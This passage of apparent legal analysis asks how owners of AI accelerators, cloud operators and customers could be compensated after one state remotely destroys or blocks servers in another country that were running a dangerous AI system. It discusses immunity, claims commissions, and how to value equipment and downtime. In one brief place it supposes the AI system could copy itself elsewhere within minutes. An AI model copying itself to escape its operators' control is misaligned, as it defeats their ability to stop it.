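A more serious problem is that diplomatic protection may not cover the largest claims in the example case. The Commission defines it as invoking a state's responsibility for an injury caused by an "internationally wrongful act". If a tribunal accepts State A's plea of necessity, there is no wrongful act during the excused period, or at least no responsibility to invoke. Diplomatic protection would still be available for the 28 late days, but the largest claims are for the 8,000 accelerators, all of which State A destroyed during the 12 excused days.

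One solution is to treat State A's refusal to pay as the wrongful act, as the United Nations commentary does when a state takes property for a public purpose and does not pay for it. State C would first ask State A to compensate the chip owner, and could take up the claim as a breach if State A refused. This assumes that a primary rule requires State A to pay for an excused takedown, which remains unsettled.

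State C could also negotiate without invoking legal responsibility. The Commission's definition of diplomatic protection excludes such approaches, so the two governments could ignore the rules on nationality and local remedies and compensate whomever they liked, including a parent company that had lost money through its subsidiary. But State C would have no legal means of forcing an answer.

If a court or tribunal has jurisdiction, State C's best course is to allege that the whole takedown was wrongful and to ask for compensation under Article 27(b) as a fallback. State A would then plead necessity, and the tribunal would already be hearing the case if it accepted that defense. The investors in the Argentine cases did roughly this, although they sued in their own names under treaties. State A could still object that the tribunal's jurisdiction covers only breaches, so State C should ask for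 wording that also covers losses from excused acts.

Finding such a court is difficult, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Paparinskis notes that the court awarded compensation only once in the twentieth century, to Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case. Albania did not agree to pay until 1992, more than 40 years after the judgment.

### Suing State A in another country's courts

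The owners could sue State A without going through a government, in the courts of the country where the damage happened. State immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not judge another country's official acts, is an obstacle. Many countries make an exception, known as the territorial tort exception, for injury or property damage on their own territory, but they disagree about how much of the wrong must have taken place there.

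Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* (2026) sorts national laws into three groups. Under each, State B's courts would treat a purely remote takedown as follows.

| What must be in State B for the exception to apply | Countries with such a law | Could the owners sue over a remote takedown? |
|---|---|---|
| The person who caused the damage | United States, Japan, parties to the European Convention on State Immunity | Probably not |
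| An act that caused the damage | United Kingdom, South Africa, Australia, Singapore | Possibly |
| Only the damage | Canada, Argentina, Israel | Probably, but no court has applied the rule to a cyber operation |

In spyware cases, courts have differed on whether a foreign state is immune when part of its conduct took place abroad. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had spied on a man in the United States through his computer, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. British judges denied immunity to Saudi Arabia in 2022 and to Bahrain in 2023 in similar cases. In the Saudi case, the judge thought it was enough that an act causing the harm had occurred in the United Kingdom, even if others had occurred elsewhere. On that reasoning, a command sent from State A that shuts down a chip in State B might count as an act in State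 B.

Oddly, under the American approach, State A would keep its immunity if it disabled the servers remotely but might lose it if its agents entered the building and did the same damage by hand.

Even a favorable law may cover only part of the loss. The British statute and the United Nations convention on state immunity, which has too few ratifications to be in force, both refer to "tangible property". Destroyed accelerators are tangible property, but a customer's erased records may not be, and 40 days of lost service almost certainly are not. American law also preserves immunity for discretionary decisions, and the decision to stop an AI system in another country is highly discretionary.

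In 2012, the ICJ ruled on Germany's complaint that Italian courts had ignored its immunity in lawsuits over Nazi crimes. The court decided only that immunity still covers the acts of armed forces during an armed conflict, and left the rest of the exception's scope unsettled. Whether the exception applies to a peacetime takedown therefore depends mostly on State B's own legislation.

Winning would not guarantee payment, because a separate immunity protects most government property from seizure by creditors. A judgment from State B's courts might be more useful for bargaining than for collecting money. Investment treaties offer another way for companies to claim against a state directly, but they usually protect only investments in that state's territory, so they may not cover these servers, which stood in State B.

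### Paying without admitting liability

States often settle such disputes by paying while denying that they owe the money. State A can then maintain that the takedown was necessary and avoid setting a precedent on Article 27(b), while the owners receive money without having to prove that State A had a legal duty to pay.

The United States has several times compensated foreign victims without accepting legal liability. One such payment followed the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American warship *Vincennes* over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice the next year. The governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims. The families were to receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others.

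The settlement with China was much faster. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake and agreed within three months to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, which it described as a voluntary payment. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters did to American diplomatic buildings in China.

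In both cases the United States said it had hit the wrong target. State A would be defending a deliberate operation, so El-Shifa is a closer comparison for the 5,000 accelerators that had been running the dangerous system. The United States maintained that the El-Shifa plant was a legitimate target and never compensated its owner.

An American payment to Japan is a better model for the 3,000 other accelerators. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and its crew. The United States carried out the test deliberately but had not meant to harm the fishermen. In January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million "without reference to the question of legal liability" and left the Japanese government to divide the money. State A could make a similar offer for bystanders' machines without conceding anything about its target.

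These payments show that a government can defend an operation and still pay for some of its effects. They are not evidence that the law required compensation, because the United States expressly denied that it did. They also suggest that the claimant's government matters a great deal. Iran had brought a case before the ICJ and China could retaliate diplomatically, while the owner of the Sudanese plant had only private lawsuits.

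### Lump sums

When many people have claims, governments often agree on a lump sum. State A would pay State C one amount for all the losses of State C's nationals, and State C would give up their claims in return. A body in State C would then decide who was eligible and divide the money. State A would get a final figure and avoid thousands of separate disputes.

Claimants bear the risk that the settlement is too small to cover their claims. In 1979, China agreed to pay $80.5 million for American property it had taken after the 1949 revolution. An American commission had already approved claims worth about $197 million before interest, so the settlement covered about 41 percent of that amount. If State C accepted a similar proportion for the 3,000 accelerators, their owner would receive about $49 million for equipment that cost $120 million.

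A settlement may give individuals rights against their own government. In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), which concerned land that Morocco had nationalized, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an international agreement on compensation could create an enforceable right to a share. State C's companies should therefore check how the agreement identifies its beneficiaries, as well as the total sum.

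### Claims commissions

A claims commission examines individual losses under rules that governments have agreed or the United Nations has imposed. The largest was the United Nations Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants. A share of Iraq's oil revenue, initially up to 30%, paid for the awards. The commission made its last payment in January 2022, more than 30 years after the invasion.

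The commission could not have held a hearing for every claim, so it sorted them into six categories and dealt first with individuals who had fled, been hurt or lost relatives. People who had left Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed sum, starting at $2,500, if they proved they had been there and left. Staff checked these claims by computer against travel and residence records, and used sampling for other large groups. Panels of experts examined the bigger losses of companies and governments more closely.

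A smaller version of this method would suit a takedown. Cloud customers with minor losses could receive a standard payment once the operator's records confirmed that they had used the data center. Specialists could meanwhile examine the claims for accelerators and large amounts of data.

The commission also reduced two weaknesses of diplomatic protection. Governments filed most claims, but a company could file its own if its government declined to. Governments had to distribute awards promptly and report on the payments, and could deduct only a small fee.

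The commission's legal basis would be harder to copy. The Security Council had already declared Iraq liable for direct losses from an unlawful invasion, so the commission did not have to decide whether Iraq owed anything. A state with a valid plea of necessity would resist such a declaration, and could veto it if it were a permanent member of the Council.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal is a more realistic model. The two governments set it up in 1981 to end the crisis over American hostages in Tehran, and neither had to admit liability before the tribunal began work. Americans with claims of $250,000 or more could present them directly, and their government presented the smaller ones. Part of Iran's frozen assets went into an account that paid successful American claimants, who have received more than $2.5 billion. After a takedown, the operator and the chip owner could likewise bring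 their own claims, and governments could present those of smaller customers.

Ukraine's experience shows how long it can take to set up a claims commission when the state that is supposed to pay does not cooperate. On December 16, 2025, 34 states and the European Union signed a convention creating an International Claims Commission for Ukraine. According to Just Security, the commission will be an independent body within the Council of Europe that reviews claims and decides how much compensation is due for Russia's invasion. Greece, Canada, the Czech Republic and Albania signed later, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

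The Claims Commission for Ukraine cannot start work until 25 signatories have ratified its convention and the commission has enough initial funding. By mid-May 2026, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Iceland, Ireland and the European Union had ratified it. Norway's parliament has also voted unanimously to join, according to Ukrinform's *Norway ratifies Convention establishing Claims Commission for Ukraine*.

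Claimants have been able to record their losses without waiting for the commission. A separate Register of Damage had received more than 150,000 claims by early May 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission*, and had recently opened categories for companies and the Ukrainian state. The fund that would pay these claims does not yet exist. After a takedown, States B, C and D could open a similar register within days, while engineers still have access to the logs and damaged machines, and negotiate payment with State A later.

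## Valuing destroyed equipment

The 8,000 accelerators in the example case cost $320 million new, but they were 18 months old when State A destroyed them. However the owners seek compensation, someone has to decide what the machines were worth that day. No tribunal has valued AI hardware after a takedown, so the methods come from cases about warships, seized factories and oil concessions.

### Whether "material loss" includes lost profit

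Article 36 requires a wrongdoer to compensate "financially assessable damage", including lost profit. In its commentary on that article, the International Law Commission (2001) excludes only the affront a state suffers when another state violates its rights. Article 27(b) refers to "material loss" and does not mention profit. Wrecked accelerators fall under both phrases, but the income they would have earned may not count as "material loss".

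State A could argue that the drafters deliberately mentioned profit in one article and left it out of the other. Some tribunals have drawn a similar line when governments take foreign property, awarding lost profits only if the taking was unlawful. A claims commission refused Wells Fargo lost profits after a lawful taking by Mexico, although it accepted that a working business is worth more than its separate parts. A state with a valid excuse looks more like a lawful taker than an unlawful one. But the International Law Commission notes that other tribunals have ignored the distinction.

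The owners would reply that "material" simply means the opposite of "moral". In Article 31, the Commission uses "material" damage to mean harm to property or other interests that has a financial value, as lost income does. This is the more natural reading, but no tribunal has confirmed it for Article 27(b).

The dispute matters less for destroyed machines than for the 12,000 undamaged ones, whose owner lost only rental income. The price of an accelerator already reflects the income a buyer expects from it, so an owner who received both that price and the machine's future earnings would be paid twice. The owner can use the money to buy new equipment and earn income again, so the remaining loss is the delay before payment, which interest can cover.

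### Which losses the takedown caused

Article 27(b) refers to loss "caused by the act in question" but gives no test of causation. The International Court of Justice's "sufficiently direct and certain" test is the obvious one to borrow. Because the Court developed it for wrongdoers, it sets an upper limit on the loss that a state with a valid excuse must compensate, and a tribunal could require a closer causal link.

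The wording of the causation test is unlikely to decide many claims for equipment. Oyarzábal notes that investment tribunals have asked instead whether the loss was foreseeable or whether the state's act was its proximate cause. He adds that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found in 2007 that the choice of formula often makes no difference, and that the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 opinion on climate change that the standard may vary with the rule broken and the kind of damage. If State A sends a command that burns out a chip, the causal link is direct under any of these tests.

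Certainty is harder to establish. Some accelerators in a large data center are always out of order, and State A does not owe the price of a working machine for one that had already failed. If 2% of the 8,000 were broken before the takedown, the claim for working machines falls by 160. State A might also show that the AI system would have wrecked some of the hardware anyway. The operator could settle much of this with its maintenance records, so it should copy them before anyone clears the building.

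The owners must also act reasonably to limit their loss. If they scrapped a damaged server that they could have repaired cheaply, they cannot expect to be paid the price of a whole server. A wrongdoer also has to reimburse reasonable spending on limiting the loss, such as the cost of storing salvaged parts.

### Four measures of value

Tribunals usually start from fair market value. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal accepted a definition of it as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when both are well informed and neither is under pressure. The several ways to estimate that price can give quite different figures for the same machines.

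**Market price** is the best evidence if people regularly buy and sell similar used equipment. It works for standard accelerators with an active resale market, but poorly for custom chips that a company makes for itself and never sells.

**Replacement cost** is the price of an equivalent machine at the time of the loss. It needs to be adjusted for age, since the owner would otherwise get a new machine in place of a used one, and for performance. If one new accelerator does the work of two old ones, the owner needs only half as many.

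**Depreciated cost** is the purchase price minus an allowance for age. The figures are easy to find in the owner's accounts, which accountants prepared before anyone was thinking about a claim. But the purchase price may be far from current prices.

**Discounted future earnings** are the income the machine would have produced, reduced because money received later is worth less and may never arrive. This method suits a data center with long-term customers at fixed prices. The International Law Commission found that tribunals accept it in principle but prefer asset-based methods, because small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result.

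The table applies the four methods to all 8,000 accelerators. The assumptions about prices and income are invented.

| Method | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Similar used machines sell for $25,000 each | $200 million |
| Replacement cost, less 30% for age | Equivalent new machines now cost $30,000 each | $168 million |
| Depreciated cost | Five-year life, equal loss of value each year | $224 million |
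| Discounted earnings at 10% a year | Each machine earns $5,000 every six months for 3.5 years | $232 million |
| Discounted earnings at 20% a year | Same income | $198 million |

The last two rows differ by about $35 million only because they use different discount rates, which reflect how risky the income is. The best approach for ordinary accelerators is to use the market price and check it against replacement cost. Depreciated cost is a reasonable fallback if resale prices are scarce.

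### How the Court valued a sunken destroyer

In *Corfu Channel (United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v. Albania)* (1949), the International Court of Justice valued the British destroyer *Saumarez* at its replacement cost at the time of its loss. Mines off Albania had wrecked the ship in October 1946 and damaged another destroyer, the *Volage*. Albania did not take part in the hearing on compensation, so the judges asked two Dutch naval experts to check Britain's figures.

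The experts valued the *Saumarez* as follows:

1. They estimated that building the same ship in 1946 would have cost £739,470, and compared this with the actual cost of a slightly larger destroyer.
2. They took off 3% because the ship was three years old, which left £717,280.
3. They added £23,300 for lost stores.
4. They subtracted £20,000 for equipment that was still usable and £3,800 for scrap.

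The result was £716,780. Britain had asked for only £700,087, and the Court awarded that amount because it could not give more than the claim.

The deduction for age was small because the experts thought that improvements to a new warship offset its early wear. Under their schedule, a destroyer lost nothing in its first year, 1% in its second and 2% in its third. The rate then rose in steps to 10% a year, leaving 5% of the value after 15 years. Equal yearly deductions would have totaled about 20% after three years instead of 3%.

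This schedule would favor the accelerators' owners. At 18 months, the accelerators were 30% of the way through a five-year life. A destroyer at the same point in its life had lost only 8% of its value, and with the same loss the 8,000 accelerators would be worth about $294 million instead of $224 million. But accelerators probably lose value fastest when they are young, because a better model may arrive within a year or two. A tribunal should therefore do as the experts did and ask how the equipment in question ages, rather than reuse their percentages.

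The surviving equipment on the *Saumarez* was worth £74,870 on paper, but the experts deducted only £20,000 for salvage because much of it had deteriorated without maintenance. Similarly, State A should not deduct the full value of surviving power supplies and network switches if its own block kept engineers from maintaining them. For the *Volage*, the experts included the cost of trial voyages after the repairs. The equivalent for a damaged server is the cost of testing it before customers use it again.

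Paparinskis writes that the case gives virtually no guidance on how judges should determine compensation. That is a fair description, because the judges said little more than that Britain's figures were reasonable. The experts' report is more helpful, but nobody challenged it at a hearing and it has no legal authority of its own.

### What happens when the proof is weak

The Court faced a much larger claim and much weaker evidence in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022). The Court had found Uganda responsible for unlawfully invading the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which claimed more than $11 billion. Years of war had destroyed many records and made others impossible to collect.

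The judges awarded overall sums within the range that the evidence suggested, taking fairness into account, and did not require documentation for each lost house. They ordered Uganda to pay $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damaged property and $60 million for natural resources. They rejected a claim for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole because the link to Uganda's conduct was not direct and certain enough.

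The judges were stricter where the Congolese government should have had evidence. They rejected the claims for the state electricity company's property and for the army's equipment for lack of proof. Data center owners resemble the electricity company more than a family whose village burned, because they have invoices, serial numbers and insurance schedules that a tribunal would expect to see. An estimate would be justified if the takedown itself had erased the records, since State A should not benefit from destroying the evidence.

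*Armed Activities* concerned an unlawful war, so it does not require a state with a valid excuse to accept estimates. A claims body set up for a takedown could still adopt that approach if the states involved agreed.

### Objections to market value as a general standard

The Commission's new project on compensation has revived an argument about whether fair market value should be the standard. Oyarzábal told his colleagues in July 2026 that fair market value is "a measure of the asset, not of the injury". It leaves out harm that does not affect an asset's price, and it can count the same income twice if a tribunal adds lost profits to a price that already includes them. He also denied that investment tribunals' use of discounted earnings had made it settled law. He wants the Commission to set out general principles and leave the choice of method to each field.

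Shao objects more broadly, in *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing*, that investment tribunals treat property as nothing more than its price in a hypothetical free market because they have borrowed the logic of private lawsuits for disputes about public policy. National legal systems often recognize that property also has social and public functions, which can limit what an owner receives.

Neither objection is a good reason to abandon market price for a commercial accelerator, which is a mass-produced tool that people buy and sell. The objections matter more for unusual equipment. A university's research cluster might sell for little because it is old, yet its loss could stop years of publicly funded work. Conversely, Shao's argument would help State A if a tribunal accepted that an owner should bear part of the cost of protecting the public.

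Money may also be the wrong form of compensation if the owners cannot buy new chips. Governments restrict exports of advanced AI chips, and manufacturers can have long waiting lists. According to the International Law Commission, states can agree on compensation in "other forms of value". State A could supply equivalent machines or issue the export licenses the owners need. Either might be worth more to them than an early payment.

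### How quickly accelerators lose value

Accelerator prices are hard to determine because large buyers negotiate privately and Nvidia, the leading maker, publishes no list prices. Press estimates in 2025 for its H100, a widely used model introduced in 2022, ranged from roughly $25,000 to $40,000, excluding the server and network.

People in the industry disagree about how long a chip stays valuable. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once its new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would be able to give the previous generation away. In November Michael Intrator, the head of the cloud company CoreWeave, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, customers had rebooked them at 95% of the original rate. Huang was selling new chips and Intrator was renting out old ones, so a tribunal should not rely on either alone.

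Rental prices have risen as well as fallen, which suggests that resale values do not fall in a straight line either. Amazon cut the rental price of some Nvidia machines by up to 45% in June 2025, then raised the price of reserved blocks of them by about 15% in January 2026.

Long delivery times can push up the price of used machines. Huang said in November 2025 that accelerators for cloud services were sold out. If new machines take months to arrive, a buyer may pay more than depreciated cost for a used one, and the owner of a destroyed machine has lost that higher value. The takedown itself could raise prices if it removes many machines from the market, but that increase should not count, because the valuation is based on the market just before the takedown.

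Companies' accounts also differ in how long they assume servers will last. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. That November, the investor Michael Burry argued that companies were overstating profits by writing off chips over too many years, given that new chip models appear every two or three years.

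The choice of useful life greatly affects the size of the claim. In the table, equipment is assumed to lose the same amount of value each year and to be worth nothing at the end of its useful life.

| Useful life | All 8,000 destroyed | 5,000 that ran the system | 3,000 that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $80 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 3 years | $160 million | $100 million | $60 million |
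| 4 years | $200 million | $125 million | $75 million |
| 5 years | $224 million | $140 million | $84 million |
| 6 years | $240 million | $150 million | $90 million |

State A will favor a short useful life for the equipment, and the owners will favor a long one. The owners' published accounts are good evidence because the owners chose the figure before the dispute. A tribunal should also ask for their tax returns, since a company may write off equipment quickly for tax purposes and slowly in its reports to shareholders, and it should have to explain the difference. Four to six years is a reasonable range for equipment in an ordinary commercial data center, but good resale data should override any of these figures.

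### Machines that ran the dangerous system

Of the $224 million, $140 million is for the 5,000 accelerators that had been running the dangerous system. State A would probably owe nothing for them under the German rule on property that causes a danger. If it does owe something, the two sides will disagree about whether the machines still had any value when State A destroyed them.

State A would argue that a well-informed buyer would have paid almost nothing for the affected machines. It might compare them to diseased livestock that a government kills to stop an epidemic, since nobody would have bought those animals either. But the law on livestock does not clearly favor State A. Under Britain's Animal Health Act 1981, the government pays for cattle with foot-and-mouth disease at their value just before they became infected. For bird flu, it pays for healthy birds that it culls but not for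 sick ones. The cattle rule encourages farmers to report an outbreak early, whereas an operator that expected no compensation for affected machines would have a reason to keep quiet about a system it could not control.

The owners would argue that software does not ruin a chip. An accelerator's working memory empties when the power goes off, and the AI system's files are stored on disks. Engineers could have replaced the disks, reinstalled the firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and reused the machines. If that work cost $3,000 a machine, a buyer would have paid $25,000 for each one instead of $28,000, so the 5,000 machines were worth $125 million.

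This answer also threatens State A's plea of necessity. If engineers could have wiped the machines in time, destroying them was not the only way to stop the danger, and State A owes full reparation for all 5,000. State A should therefore be careful about conceding that the machines were reusable, even to seem reasonable about the price.

The plea can still succeed if cleaning was possible but too slow. Wiping thousands of machines requires physical access and probably days of work, while an AI system might copy itself elsewhere in minutes. State A may have had no other way to stop it on day 1, even if engineers could have cleaned the hardware by day 10. The plea can also succeed if engineers discovered a safe cleaning method only afterwards, since a tribunal judges the plea on the evidence reasonably available at the time.

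In such a case, the machines' value depends on what would have happened without the takedown. The owners might have regained control and cleaned them, or they might have lost them for good. A tribunal could estimate it as:

value = chance of recovery × (value when clean − cost of cleaning)

With a 60% chance of recovery, each machine was worth 0.6 × ($28,000 − $3,000), or $15,000, and all 5,000 were worth $75 million. The 60% would be a rough guess, but using it is better than valuing the machines at either zero or the full price.

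| Could engineers have cleaned the machines? | Plea for destroying them | Value of the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No | Can succeed | Salvage only |
| Yes, in time to stop the danger | Fails | $125 million |
| Yes, but too late to stop the danger | Can succeed | $75 million at a 60% chance of recovery |

The 3,000 bystanders' machines raise no such problem. They had not run the system, so only the risk that it might spread would have put off a buyer.

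### Interest

Settling a claim can take years, and interest compensates the owners for the wait. Article 38 allows interest only when full reparation requires it, starting from the date when the state should have paid. The article applies to states that acted wrongfully, so it is only a model for the period when the shutdown was excused.

If the takedown was excused, it is unclear when interest should start, because State A may not have owed anything on the day it destroyed the machines. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the International Court of Justice's predecessor awarded interest only from the date of its judgment, which had fixed the amount. In 1912, arbitrators ruling on a Russian claim against the Ottoman Empire used the date of the formal demand. The date of demand suits a takedown better because it gives State A time to learn what the owners want but doesn't let it save money by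 stalling after that. The owners should therefore send a documented claim early, even if some figures are provisional.

Simple interest at 5% on the $84 million for the 3,000 bystanders' machines would add $25.2 million over six years. Compound interest, which is also calculated on earlier interest, would add about $28.6 million. The International Law Commission found in 2001 that most authority was against compound interest unless special circumstances justified it. Investment tribunals have since awarded it more readily, but Oyarzábal doubts that it belongs in the general law. He cites a dispute over land in Costa Rica that was worth $4.15 million when the government took it. The award 22 years later was about $16 million.

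Interest must also match the date of valuation. If a tribunal values property at the date of its award, it may refuse interest because the figure is already current. That method can help the owner of land, which may have gained value since the loss, but it would badly undercompensate the owner of an accelerator, which might be worth nothing six years later. For AI hardware, a tribunal should use the value at the time of the loss, as in *Corfu Channel*, and add interest.

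### When an insurer has already paid

The chip owner may have received an insurance payment long before State A offers anything, although many policies exclude acts of governments. In most countries, an insurer that pays for a loss may take over the owner's claim against whoever caused it, a rule called subrogation. The insurer's claim is no stronger than the owner's, so if Article 27(b) means State A owes the owner nothing, the insurer can't recover from State A either.

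State A should pay for each machine only once, even if the insurer and the owner both have claims. If the policy covers $70 million of the $84 million, State A would owe $70 million to the insurer and $14 million to the owner. If the policy instead covers the price of new machines and pays $120 million, the insurer can still recover only $84 million, because State A destroyed used machines.

It would be odd to accept any argument by State A that an insured owner no longer has a material loss, since the owner paid premiums for its own protection, not for State A's. The loss also remains, because the insurer now bears it and will pass it on to other customers through higher premiums.

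Nationality is a more serious obstacle. If a chip owner from State C transfers its claim to an insurer from State E, this breaks the continuous nationality that diplomatic protection requires, and it may be that neither government is clearly entitled to bring the claim. The simplest precaution is for the owner to keep the claim in its own name and promise the insurer a share of any payment. A settlement between governments could also avoid the problem by stating that insurers are eligible for compensation.

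An insurer cannot expect compensation for every loss it suffers because of a takedown. After a German submarine sank the *Lusitania* in 1915, American life insurers sought compensation for paying out on passengers' policies earlier than expected. Edwin Parker, the umpire, rejected their claims in 1924 because Germany's act was not the legal cause of losses that arose from the insurers' own contracts. An insurer that takes over the chip owner's claim is in a better position because it is claiming for the destroyed machines themselves.

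## Valuing downtime and lost data

The 12,000 undamaged accelerators in the example case earned nothing for 40 days. Cloud customers lost working time, and one customer in State D lost the only copy of its records. These losses are harder to value than a destroyed chip because they depend on what people would have done if the servers had kept running.

### What the strikes on Amazon's data centers cost

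The best real-world evidence of how far losses from downtime and lost data spread, and how long they last, comes from a war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Because these were acts of war, they are no guide to what a state owes after a peacetime takedown. According to Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, the public record does not establish whether the strikes were lawful even under the law of armed conflict.

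AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that one can take over when another fails. The zones are physically separate but all within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and many customers' backup arrangements could not handle the loss. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, lists outages at three large banks, the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app.

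A second zone failed in Bahrain in April, which took that whole region offline. On April 30 Amazon said repairs would take several more months. The number of disrupted services was unclear. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) gave 31 for both countries, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) gave 37 for the Emirates alone.

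On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates was permanently lost, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. The company was still working on the other two zones in the Emirates and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS said in a notice quoted by Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that most customers had by then restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach.

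Amazon has published little about what the strikes cost. It waived customers' usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, and it was still not billing them at the end of April. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to investors for the first quarter, includes the damaged data centers under "other operating expense". That item rose from $308 million a year earlier to $447 million, but it also covers unrelated costs, and Amazon gives no separate figure for the strikes. The quarter ended before the second zone in Bahrain failed. Neither the waiver nor the reported expense includes customers' own losses.

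### The operator's lost income

Suppose the operator in the example case rents out each accelerator for $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day. The table gives the lost rent before deducting any costs the operator saved.

| Accelerators | Excused period (12 days) | Late period (28 days) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 undamaged | $8.64 million | $20.16 million | $28.8 million |
| 3,000 destroyed, in ordinary use | $2.16 million | $5.04 million | $7.2 million |

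For the undamaged machines, the $20.16 million is the only loss for which State A clearly owes full reparation, because it had no excuse for its block after day 12. Full reparation includes lost profit. To recover the $8.64 million, the operator would have to show that State A owes compensation for an excused act and that "material loss" includes lost income.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has compensated a similar loss. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been refueling fishing boats off its coast, and detained it for months. In 1999 the tribunal rejected Guinea's plea of necessity and awarded about $2.1 million to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where the ship was registered. The award included income the ship would have earned from charter. The owner of a detained ship, like the owner of a blocked server, gets the property back but loses the use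 of it in the meantime. Because the plea failed, the ruling supports the claim for the late period but leaves open whether compensation is due for the excused period.

The operator should not expect the full $60 a day, because some machines would have stood idle anyway and a machine that is switched off uses no electricity. If customers would have rented 80% of the machines, and each rented machine cost $8 a day to run, the loss for the late period falls to about $14 million. The operator need not deduct wages, loan payments or rent for the building, because it had to keep paying them.

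State A should also compare this claim with the one for destroyed equipment. The estimate of discounted earnings in the previous section assumed that each accelerator earned $5,000 every six months, or about $27 a day. The operator should have to explain why the two claims use different rates, because otherwise it could choose whichever rate gives the larger payment for each claim. The difference can be legitimate, since a forecast over several years allows for fixed costs, idle time and falling rents.

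Revenue doesn't resume as soon as a block ends. Suppose engineers need five days to check and restart the servers. If State A had lifted its block at the end of day 12, service would have returned after day 17. It lifted the block at the end of day 40 instead, so service returned after day 45. The delay still added 28 days of downtime, and the five days of checks belong with the losses from the original takedown.

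Losses from customers who leave are harder to divide. If a customer canceled its contract on day 6, State A can argue that ending the block on time would not have brought the customer back. The operator would then have to show that it could have rented the same machines to someone else, which should be easy when accelerators are in short supply.

### Paying twice for a destroyed machine

Adding the $7.2 million in lost rent for the 3,000 destroyed accelerators to the $84 million for the equipment would mostly be a double payment, because the $28,000 price of each machine already reflects the $2,400 of rent it would have earned over those 40 days. Interest for the 40-day wait is much smaller, about $460,000 at 5% a year on $84 million.

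The calculation changes if the operator leases the chips from another company. Suppose it pays the chip owner $35 a day for each accelerator and charges customers $60. The price of the machine makes up for the chip owner's lost rent, but not for the operator's lost margin of $25 a day, so the operator has a claim of its own.

If the lease makes the operator keep paying after the machine is gone, the operator is $60 a day worse off than before, while the chip owner collects both rent and the price of the machine. A tribunal can prevent this by considering all the claims for a machine together. Their total should not exceed the machine's value plus the operator's margin, with interest.

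State A's delay could cause a separate loss. If the operator had 3,000 replacement machines ready to start on day 21 and the block kept them idle until day 40, the operator lost another 20 days of rent, or $3.6 million, which the price of the old machines does not cover.

### Service credits and customers' actual losses

Cloud providers usually compensate customers for downtime with service credits, which are discounts on later bills. AWS's standard terms for its main computing service have offered a credit of 10% of the monthly charge if availability falls below 99.99%, 30% if it falls below 99%, and 100% if it falls below 95%. The terms exclude events beyond Amazon's reasonable control, so the waiver in March 2026 may have been more generous than they required.

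Even a full refund of cloud charges can be tiny compared with the customer's loss. Suppose an online retailer in State C pays the operator $10,000 a month and makes a profit of $10,000 a day through its website. If it cannot trade for 40 days, it loses $400,000, but the refund for those days is about $13,300.

The limit in the contract protects the operator, not State A, which never agreed to it with the customer. State A could still point out that the retailer cannot claim charges the operator has already refunded.

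Some courts might make a provider pay more than its contract allows. Tech Policy Press describes a dispute over a private flight that an operator canceled in 2015, when Saudi Arabia suddenly closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. Dubai's courts ruled against the flight operator in 2017, reasoning that it had promised a result and that anyone signing a contract during a regional war should expect military disruption. A data center operator would have a better defense after a first takedown, because few companies expect a foreign government to disable their servers, but that defense will be weaker in later cases.

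### Where the chain of losses ends

A shutdown hurts the retailer, then the shoppers who use its website, then the suppliers who sell it goods. A tribunal has to limit which of these losses it compensates. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000 for the damage to land. They refused to compensate local businesses that had lost trade because their customers were poorer, calling that loss "too indirect, remote, and uncertain". On that reasoning, State A would owe nothing to the retailer's suppliers.

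The retailer itself has a better case, since State A disabled the machines the retailer was using and must have known that a cloud data center has customers. A tribunal could well find the retailer's loss "sufficiently direct and certain" if the retailer can prove its usual sales. The tribunal should deduct sales that were only postponed, such as those to shoppers who wanted an item on day 10 and bought it on day 41.

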